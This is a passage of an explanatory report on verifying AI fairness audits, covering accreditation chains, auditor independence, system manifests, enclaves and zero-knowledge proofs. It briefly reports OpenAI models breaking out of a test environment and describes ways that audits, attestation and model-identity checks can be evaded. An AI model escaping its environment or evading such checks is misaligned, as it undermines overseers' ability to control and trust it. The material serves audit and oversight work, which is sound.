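Any authority on a browser's list could vouch for any website, so the weakest one put every website at risk. Google was exposed even though it hadn't done business with DigiNotar and nobody had broken into its own systems. Similarly, if an intruder at a certificate authority issued a certificate in an auditor's name for the intruder's own key, any software that trusted that authority would accept a forged credential signed with that key and showing a ratio of 0.98. The `did:web` method has a similar weakness, because the buyer's software relies on website certificates when it downloads the key file.

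Auditors had also certified DigiNotar against the European standard for certificate issuers, yet Fox-IT found that its public web servers ran outdated software, the servers examined had no antivirus protection, and a weak password opened all the certificate-issuing machines. Official supervision hadn't helped much either. DigiNotar was registered to issue qualified certificates under the EU rules of the time, and the Dutch telecoms regulator ended that registration only in mid-September.

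Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September, about three weeks after the forum post.

A buyer who deals with the same auditor regularly can copy Chrome's defence by saving the auditor's key and treating any unexpected new key as suspicious. A first-time buyer has no saved key and should get the key from two unrelated sources, such as the auditor's website and a business register, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

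### From the accreditor to the credential

A buyer that knows which firm signed still has to find out whether the firm can do a fairness audit. There are too many auditors for every buyer to investigate each one. Trade in physical goods handles this problem with a chain of organisations that vouch for each other.

UN/CEFACT's *Transparency Graphs* describes such a chain for a product's greenhouse gas emissions. The manufacturer states a figure, and an assessment body confirms it. A national accreditation authority confirms that the assessment body is competent, and ILAC, an international association of accreditors, confirms that the authority is a member. There are thousands of assessment bodies but not many more accreditation authorities than countries. A buyer therefore needs only a short list of trusted authorities, and software can follow the links from any product up to a name on the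 list.

Each link has to cover the right subject as well as the right organisation. UN/CEFACT gives the example of a body that is accredited to test the strength of steel but issues an emissions certificate. The accreditation and the certificate both have valid signatures, but UN/CEFACT calls the combination fraudulent. It could also be an honest mistake, and the buyer's software should reject it either way.

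The closest existing accreditation chain for AI covers management systems. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditors, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets them for firms that certify any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. BSI, for example, holds accreditations in this chain from the British and Dutch authorities.

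That accreditation covers audits of policies and procedures, so a firm that linked it to the screening system's fairness audit would be doing what the steel tester did. Accreditation as a testing laboratory (ISO/IEC 17025) or a product certifier (ISO/IEC 17065) would fit better, but the accreditor would first need an agreed method of fairness testing to judge the firm against. Agreement on a method for safety assessments may not last. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

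Jeyakumar and colleagues provide a format for the accreditor's side of the chain. An accreditor's statement about the example's auditor might look like this, leaving out the `@context` and `proof` fields:

```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "RecognizedEntityCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:accreditor.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-01-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-12-31T23:59:59Z",
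  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:auditor.example",
    "type": "RecognizedEntity",
    "legalName": "Example Audit Ltd",
    "recognizedTo": {
      "type": "RecognizedAction",
      "action": "issue",
      "recognizedBy": "did:web:accreditor.example",
      "outputValidation": {
        "id": "https://accreditor.example/schemas/fairness-v1.json",
        "type": "JsonSchema",
        "digestMultibase": "uEiBk4..."
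      }
    }
  }
}
```

Under the `outputValidation` field, the accreditor recognises this firm only as an issuer of credentials that match its fairness-audit schema, so a red-team report from the same firm would not be covered. The hash prevents anyone from replacing the schema with a looser one without detection.

The buyer begins with its own list of trusted organisations, which might contain only a few national accreditors. Its software then works upwards from the audit credential:

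1. Look for the auditor on the buyer's list, and stop if it is there.
2. Otherwise, follow the `recognizedIn` link in the credential's issuer field to the accreditor's credential.
3. Check that credential's signature and dates, and confirm that it lists the auditor's identifier.
4. Look for the accreditor on the buyer's list. If it is missing, go up another level in the same way, and give up after a set number of levels.

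These steps establish that a trusted accreditor has listed the auditor, but not what for. The draft has a second procedure, in which the software looks up the auditor's identifier, finds the address where the auditor publishes credentials about itself and retrieves the accreditor's credential from there. It then reports separately whether a trusted organisation recognises the auditor and whether that recognition covers this kind of credential. A buyer whose software ran only the simpler procedure could accept a fairness audit from the steel tester.

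The second procedure checks the scope of the auditor's recognition but not the scopes of the organisations above the auditor. A body that a national authority had recognised only to accredit steel laboratories could therefore recognise a fairness auditor, and the chain would still pass. Jeyakumar and colleagues list a similar threat, in which a compromised entry lower in the chain gains trust from everything above it. They recommend limiting chain length and validating each link independently. For AI audits, the buyer's software should also check the scope at every level.

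### Why an auditor can't vouch for its own accreditation

A fraudster could write a fairness audit for the screening system, add "accredited by the national accreditation authority" to the issuer field and sign it with his own key. The signature would pass because it shows only that his key signed the audit. Adding a `recognizedIn` link doesn't prove accreditation either, since he can link to the authority's real list without appearing on it. The buyer can rely on the claim only after their software has opened the list, checked the authority's signature and found the issuer's identifier there.

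A more careful fraudster could also invent an accreditor by registering a plausible domain, creating a key and signing a list of accredited firms that includes his own. Every signature and link in the chain would pass, and the fraud would fail only because the invented accreditor isn't on the buyer's list of trusted accreditors. The buyer must therefore get that list from somewhere other than the credentials it is checking. Jeyakumar and colleagues let anyone, including an individual, issue recognition credentials and leave the verifier to choose whom to trust.

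A buyer can confirm an auditor's accreditation without contacting the accreditor if the developer sends a copy of the accreditor's credential along with the audit. The accreditor's signature protects the copy as well as it protects the original. However, a copy made before the accreditor removed the auditor still has a valid signature, so for an important purchase the buyer should download a fresh one. The drawback of downloading is that the accreditor can see which auditor the buyer is checking.

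In September 2026, the W3C draft carried a warning that it was "not fit for production deployment". In November, the working group expected to reach the next formal stage by early December, according to W3C TAG's *WG New Spec*, a public review thread. Until accreditors publish credentials like these, a careful buyer has to look up the auditor on the accreditor's website and compare the scope by eye.

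### PIP implants and the genuine certificate

A chain can also give false assurance even when every link is authentic. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them worldwide. From 2001 it filled many of them with industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

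The implants carried the CE mark that European law requires. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system. The German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland as a notified body, meaning an organisation that can assess products under EU law. The certificate was real, and if all these documents had been verifiable credentials, they would have passed every check described so far.

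TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud before the visits, and TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was a victim too. One German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't buying the approved silicone.

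Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The German courts rejected her claim. In France, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

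An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor booked its tests in advance and the developer prepared a special version of the system for them. A credential can't prevent this, but it can expose thin scrutiny by recording whether the auditor gave notice, whether it compared the developer's account with independent records, and who supplied the system it tested. Readers of PIP's certificate would have benefited from knowing that no implants had been tested.

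### Who may audit AI under current rules

The rules that require AI audits have mostly developed separately from the rules on who is fit to carry them out. In the United States, the two sets of rules come from different states.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

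California has begun to define who is qualified. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant:

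- can assess AI risks and explain its metrics and methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. Grounds to consider include false statements in its audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The law doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or to undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

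A companion law, AB 1405, sets stricter rules for auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the agency must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The registration rule might therefore not cover an audit that the screening system's developer commissions only to reassure buyers.

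The White House has taken a looser approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

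The companies later agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance, possibly before an auditor hired in late December has found anything.

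In the EU, notified bodies audit some AI systems. National authorities designate these bodies, check their competence and independence, and can withdraw the designation. But the AI Act involves them mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. It classes recruitment software as high-risk but lets the provider carry out the required conformity assessment itself.

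These rules would therefore do little to help the employer in the example. The Illinois law and the White House accord concern frontier developers, California's criteria don't exist yet, and the EU would accept the developer's own assessment. New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but the city doesn't approve auditors in advance.

The available sanctions are just as uneven. California will be able to remove an organisation's designation, and an accreditor can withdraw accreditation. The White House accord provides no penalty for the auditor or the developer if an auditor hired under it does poor work. The buyer can still sue under ordinary law if it has a contract with the auditor, but usually only the developer has one. A buyer spending a lot on the system could therefore reasonably ask the auditor to accept liability to it in writing.

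### Independence and who pays

The developer in the example chose the auditor and paid its fee. If the fee is $50,000 a year and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, writing one would cost the auditor an expected $20,000 in next year's income, even though the contract doesn't link the fee to the result.

California's SB 813 allows the audited company to pay fees at reasonable market rates, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the findings. This rules out a success fee for a clean report, but it doesn't affect the $20,000.

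The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

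The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a safety assessment that rests on judgement. But the experiment is still a strong reason to doubt that professional standards are enough when the client chooses the auditor.

Developers can also support auditors with computing credits. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in its inquiry into the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. It therefore depended on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its tools, though this doesn't mean it softened its findings. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises a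 similar worry about Anthropic, asking whether its approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

Audit firms tend to propose professional rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord's main gap is that it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. She adds that a firm shouldn't assess controls it helped design.

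These are sensible proposals, but Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if they became standard. The proposals also let the developer choose the auditor. Desai acknowledges that costs could shut out smaller developers.

The companies that auditors would examine have interests too, and they disagree. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the removal of a proposed state commission and state safety standards from SB 813, but still called a California framework for verifiers premature. According to Xinhua, BSA was concerned that California would create its own regime while international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. A large developer can afford audits more easily than a small competitor, and a single national system would spare it from meeting different rules in each state.

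AVERI, a non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes independent audits of frontier developers. It doesn't sell audits, but its influence would grow if they became compulsory. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group partly funded by technology companies, treats independence as a matter of degree in its 2025 survey *Assessing AI*. Recording the degree of independence in a credential is more useful than a yes-or-no field, because almost every outside auditor would answer "yes".

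A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, as in Gujarat. This would remove the auditor's reason to please the developer and would suit compulsory audits like those in Illinois. It would be harder for frontier models, because few people have the skills to audit them, and many who do have worked for one of the developers or hope to. Stan notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to support its oversight of AI, which is a partial version of this approach.

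For the screening system, the auditor could let readers judge its independence for themselves by adding a few facts to the credential:

```json
"independence": {
  "auditorChosenBy": "Developer",
  "paidBy": "Developer",
  "feeDependsOnResult": false,
  "shareOfAuditorIncome": "12% in the past year",
  "otherWorkForDeveloper": "None in the past three years",
  "freeSupport": "System access worth about $4,000",
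  "developerSawDraft": true
}
```

The auditor writes these entries about itself, so they are as open to doubt as its claim to be accredited. The buyer can ask the developer to confirm some of them, but the developer may have the same reason to hide a conflict. An accreditor or regulator with access to the auditor's accounts could check the 12% figure and remove the auditor from its list if the figure was false.

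## Showing that the audited system is the one in use

The auditor tested version 3.1 of the screening system on 14 July. An applicant whom the employer rejects in October needs to know whether the same system scored her. The employer can tell her the product's name and version, but systems with the same name can behave differently.

Any hosting company can download an open language model such as Qwen3.8-27B and sell access to it, and each may run it differently. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of these services, honest providers choose their own randomness settings, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, usually without documenting them. The study set aside ten services as special cases because they ran heavily compressed copies of the model, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's randomness setting, though all ten sold the model under its usual name.

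### A manifest for the whole system

An auditor can pin down the system by listing everything that affects its decisions.

| Part | How a change could affect applicants | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A different model scores everyone differently | Hash of the weight files |
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) | Scores shift slightly, which matters near the cut-off | Number format, and hash of the compressed files |
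| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | "Prefer recent experience" could penalise people returning from parental leave | Hash of the text |
| Filters | Hidden instructions in a CV could reach the model | Hash of the code and rules |
| Retrieval data (documents the system looks up) | An outdated job description could reject suitable people | Hash of a dated copy |
| Tools | A broken page reader could miss applicants' portfolios | Hash of the code, or name and version of an outside service |
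| Decision threshold | Fewer or more people pass | The number itself |

The system manifest is a file that contains these entries:

```json
{
  "system": "urn:example:screening-system:3.1",
  "weights": "sha256:9b07e1...",
  "numberFormat": "8-bit",
  "temperature": 0,
  "systemPrompt": "sha256:41cc5a...",
  "inputFilter": "sha256:e80d92...",
  "retrievalData": "sha256:7f3b06...",
  "tools": "sha256:c25a4e...",
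  "scoreNeeded": 70
}
```

The auditor's software converts the manifest to a standard form, hashes it and puts the hash in the credential. If any entry changes, the hash changes too, and anyone with both versions of the manifest can see which entry changed.

Suppose the employer gets too many applications in September and raises the score needed from 70 to 75. The model file and every other file the developer supplied stay the same. But the higher cut-off rejects everyone who scored from 70 to 74, and in the auditor's sample of warehouse applicants, more of group B's passes fell in that range.

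| Score needed | Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 264 of 800 (33%) | 0.825 |
| 75 | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 168 of 800 (21%) | 0.70 |

The manifest's hash would not match, but a credential that identified the system only by a hash of the developer's release still would, even though the ratio has fallen well below 0.80.

The manifest's hash also changes when someone corrects a typo in the prompt. A mismatch shows that the system has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change justifies suspending the credential.

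Some parts of the system are hard to hash. Retrieval data may change every day, so the auditor might have to record the rules for updating it instead. If the developer rents its language model from another company, it can't hash the weights and has to rely on that company's version name. Agent Manifest, an open standard for AI agents described in Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, may offer a starting point.

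A manifest in a credential describes the system that the auditor examined. Someone still has to show that the employer's live system matches it.

| Proof | Rough cost | Who the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's signed statement | Minutes of staff time | The employer, and the developer for anything on its servers |
| Outside tests | Cents to a few dollars, plus the tester's time | The tester, and the provider not to treat test requests differently |
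| Trusted execution environment | A few per cent more computing on recent hardware, plus engineering | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever lists the approved software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing for one answer from a mid-sized language model | The designers of the proof system and its software, and whoever chose the test data |

### A signed statement from the employer

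The employer can sign a statement such as "From 1 September to 30 November we used the system with this manifest hash," but the employer could still be lying.

The employer may also make an honest mistake about which system it is using. It knows the cut-off it chose, but the weights and the prompt are probably on the developer's servers. The developer should therefore sign the entries for the weights and the prompt, and the employer should sign the entry for the cut-off. An employer that runs the software on its own machines can hash the files itself and compare the hashes with the developer's signed list.

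A statement like this is easy to make, but it is more useful than that suggests. If records later show that the cut-off was 75 in October, the employer can't easily deny having claimed otherwise. That gives an honest company a reason to check before signing, and it gives a regulator a specific claim to pursue.

### Testing for a substituted model

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to detect this from outside.

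Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Models often gave the correct family name, but fewer than 5% of answers about their size or compression were right, and a line in the system prompt could make a model give a false name. Earlier work had found that software trained to recognise a model's writing style was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but when Cai and colleagues compared models with their own compressed copies, its accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing.

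Log probabilities, which show how likely each piece of text was under the model, are stronger evidence. But the provider decides whether to reveal them, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not.

*API-TAIL* needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends about 200 different prompts to the service, then runs its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. For each token in an answer, *s* is the surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability that the tester's copy gave it), *H* is the surprise the copy would expect on average at that point, and *σ*² is the variance. The score for the whole answer is:

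z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer that the advertised model wrote should score near 0 and rarely above 3. The tester first adjusts one temperature setting to bring the whole batch's scores as close to 0 as possible, which removes most of the effect of a provider's own settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3, and the service fails if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce.

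The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. When the researchers simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It performed worst when the substitute was a previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. At the same 10% rate, it detected this substitute 42% of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but almost never with longer answers and the provider's default settings. Each test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor (GPU).

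This test would help less with the screening system. It requires a copy of the weights, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models, and written answers, whereas the screening system returns a score. It is also designed to ignore changes to the default system prompt, because honest providers make them, but a new prompt could matter as much to a fairness audit as a new model.

A simpler test would suit the screening system better. The auditor could keep some applications and their scores in July, then resubmit them in October through the employer's normal process. An application that scored 72 would have passed in July but would fail with the cut-off at 75, so a handful like it would expose the change. The auditor could even choose the applications at random. In the sample, 216 of the 2,000 applicants scored between 70 and 74, so 30 randomly chosen applications would have a 97% chance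 of including at least one in that range.

The test works only if the system gives the same application the same score each time or the auditor allows for the variation. As with the canaries in a fairness audit, the test is unreliable if the provider can recognise the auditor's applications and treat them differently. A pass also applies only to the time of the test, because the provider could change the system later.

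### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can sign a report of which software it is running. In principle, neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read or alter what is inside.

When software starts in the enclave, the processor hashes it, and this hash is the measurement. A key that never leaves the hardware signs the measurement, and anyone elsewhere can check the signed report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* sets out three checks:

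1. The signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches a list of approved software that the reader trusts.
3. The report includes a fresh random number from the reader, which rules out a replay.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to back up the facts that developers publish about their models. One of its enclaves takes a model and a test dataset, calculates accuracy or fairness, and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the data. One example of a fairness measure in the paper is the difference between two groups' rejection rates. For the warehouse applicants at the original cut-off, this would be 67% − 60%, or seven percentage points.

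A second enclave runs the model on one person's data and signs hashes of the model, the input and the output. If both reports contain the same model hash, the rejected applicant can tell that the fairness result belongs to the model that made this decision.

Laminator handled only small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters (weights). The test data were census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The reader had to trust Intel, which made the chip, and anyone who vouched for the quality of the test data.

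### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models and to cases where the developer and auditor don't trust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't reveal its test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
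2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that ties the public key to the image.
3. The developer checks the report, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test program and data.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in an isolated area so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
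5. The hardware signs a report that ties the hashes of the model, program and data to one overall result. The enclave publishes it in a transparency log.
6. To serve the public, a new enclave downloads that report and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down.
7. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer with its own signed report, which ties together the model, the audit result, the question and the answer.

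The user's software then checks that the hardware vendor's signature is valid, that the enclave started from the published image, and that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It also hashes the question and answer to confirm that the report is about this exchange. The user can keep the report and show it to a regulator if the answer turns out to be harmful.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real conversations with AI, a few of them attempts to get past its safeguards). The enclaves had little memory and no access to a GPU, so the team compressed the model's weights to four bits each.

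| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the ordinary processor and excludes the enclave's added cost.

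The design also lets a developer audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model. An enclave compresses the model and signs a report linking the hashes of the two versions. This shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the table, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differ by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, although a difference in how much text they could take in may explain part of this. For a screening system, the auditor should test the exact files that will score applicants.

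An enclave will also sign the result of a bad test, such as one that divides by the wrong group's rate.

### Faster hardware and a first pilot

Newer hardware has removed most of the overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Laminator, combines an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. In tests on language models of about four to eight billion parameters, measuring and signing added less than 11% to the time for common tasks, but took up about 40% of the time for some work on large datasets that stayed on disk.

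In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across up to eight newer GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Some standard software lost 30–40% until they reconfigured it. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they did not test security.

Developers have begun to use the method on commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that AVERI and Singapore's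 AI Safety Institute ran the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI had rehearsed the method in 2024 on GPT-2, an old public model.

The pilot solved the problem of secrecy between developer and evaluator, but neither announcement describes how a Gemini customer could check that the public service runs the weights the evaluators tested. Steps 6 and 7 in Attestable Audits are meant to provide this check.

Other projects cover different lines of the manifest. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) runs an AI agent and an open-source safety filter together in an enclave, so a user can check that the filter ran before the agent replied, but not that the filter caught everything. *Cove* offers reusable building blocks for multi-party audits, because earlier projects had each built a protocol from scratch. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes enclaves that issue certificates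 about confidential models and datasets. An auditor could link to these certificates as evidence.

Running everything in an enclave isn't always practical, particularly when training a large model. In the scheme from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider works on ordinary machines and records hashes of the intermediate results as it goes. A customer can later pick parts of the work for an enclave to repeat. If 1% of the parts were wrong, repeating 300 parts chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones.

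### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

WhatsApp uses enclaves to run AI features such as message summaries without letting its owner, Meta, read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed this system and found 28 problems before launch, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

In one case, the system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had measured it. An insider could have changed the system's behaviour through those files, and the signed report would still have passed every check. The screening system could easily have the same weakness, because developers usually keep settings such as the cut-off and the prompt in configuration files. If the enclave loads them after the measurement, the employer can move the cut-off to 75 without changing the report.

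Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the system rather than from the idea of enclaves, but it expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, Census Labs tested cloud machines with confidential GPUs. The basic protections worked as intended, but the source code for some of the measured firmware wasn't public, so outsiders could confirm that this firmware hadn't changed but couldn't check what it did. Where source code is public, *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes compiling the program inside an enclave to show that it came from that code.

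Physical attacks, which require access to the machine itself, are harder to dismiss because the company being audited may own the machine. It would then have more time alone with the hardware than an intruder would. Researchers have published physical attacks on several makes of enclave, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from the threats they defend against. Someone who took a signing key from one processor could use it to produce false reports that look genuine.

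Defenders of enclaves have some good replies. The developer can rent machines from a cloud company so its own staff can't touch them, although the reader then has to trust the cloud company. Readers can accept reports only from listed processors with up-to-date firmware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so a reader can choose which vendor to trust. But the weights and test questions are then only as safe as the weakest enclave.

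The reader also relies on whoever writes the list of approved measurements. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives this job to a separate authority, which also controls the release of the key that unlocks the model. For an audit, the auditor or a regulator should keep the list, because a developer who kept it could add an altered version of the system.

These risks seem acceptable for a hiring tool, because a developer that wants to mislead an employer has much easier options than breaking into a processor. A government checking whether a rival has kept to an agreement about powerful AI would have to assume a far more capable opponent.

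### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In an audit, the hidden data are usually the model's weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a salted hash. It reveals nothing about them, and the developer can't later claim that it belongs to different weights. If *C* is the commitment and *D* is the auditor's test data, the developer can then prove this statement:

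There are weights *W* and a salt *r* such that Commit(*W*, *r*) = *C*, and running *W* on *D* gives an impact ratio of 0.825.

*ZKBoost* (2026) shows how to prove that a developer trained a decision-tree model correctly, and gives three properties that such a proof needs. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. A developer without data that make the statement true can produce one only with negligible probability. The proof reveals nothing about the hidden data beyond the commitments.

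The proof therefore establishes that the committed model gives this result on this data, but not that the data resemble real applicants or that the labels are correct. The auditor should choose the test data after the developer has published its commitment, because a developer that sees the data before committing to a model can train one to do well on those particular applications.

The proof also does not show that the employer uses the committed model. Showing that requires a separate proof for each decision, checked against the same commitment. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service that returns such a proof with every answer. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves a language model's computation one layer at a time. There, the user's software also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

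### From small networks to language models

Three projects from 2024 laid the groundwork for audits of this kind. FairProof addressed individual fairness in small neural networks by proving how far the details of one person's application could vary before a change in a protected trait such as sex could alter the decision. OATH addressed fairness between groups. It checked a sample of the answers a service had given its customers, which ties the result to the model in use. ZKAudit had developers commit to their training data and weights and prove that training on that data had produced those weights. An auditor could then ask questions about either, such as whether the training data contained a copyrighted work. ZKAudit worked on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

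*FairZK* (2025) scaled a fairness proof to a model with 47 million parameters and produced it in 343 seconds. It saved time by calculating fairness from the weights and summary facts about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. Its result is therefore a different measure from the impact ratio, and an auditor couldn't present it as the impact ratio in a credential.

Language models are much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds, checking the proof took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes. If the screening system used a model of this size and scored each application in one run, proving the results for all 2,000 warehouse applicants would keep one machine busy for about nine days. This might be tolerable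 for a yearly audit, but in daily use the machine could prove only about 220 decisions a day.

The paper's own method is far quicker, with proofs that take about 12 milliseconds to check, because it checks a single path through the network instead of the whole calculation. However, it reveals the weights along that path, and its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

Researchers are also working on bigger models. The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and its proofs are the same size regardless of model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its proving times are sums of separately measured operations, not timings of complete runs. The developer computes the commitment to the released weights once and can reuse it in every later audit.

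Many of these systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with simpler arithmetic that is easier to prove. The proven model can then give slightly different scores from the one the developer normally runs, which could change the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff. The developer should either use the proven version for real decisions or have the auditor measure how often the two disagree.

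### Including the cut-off in the proof

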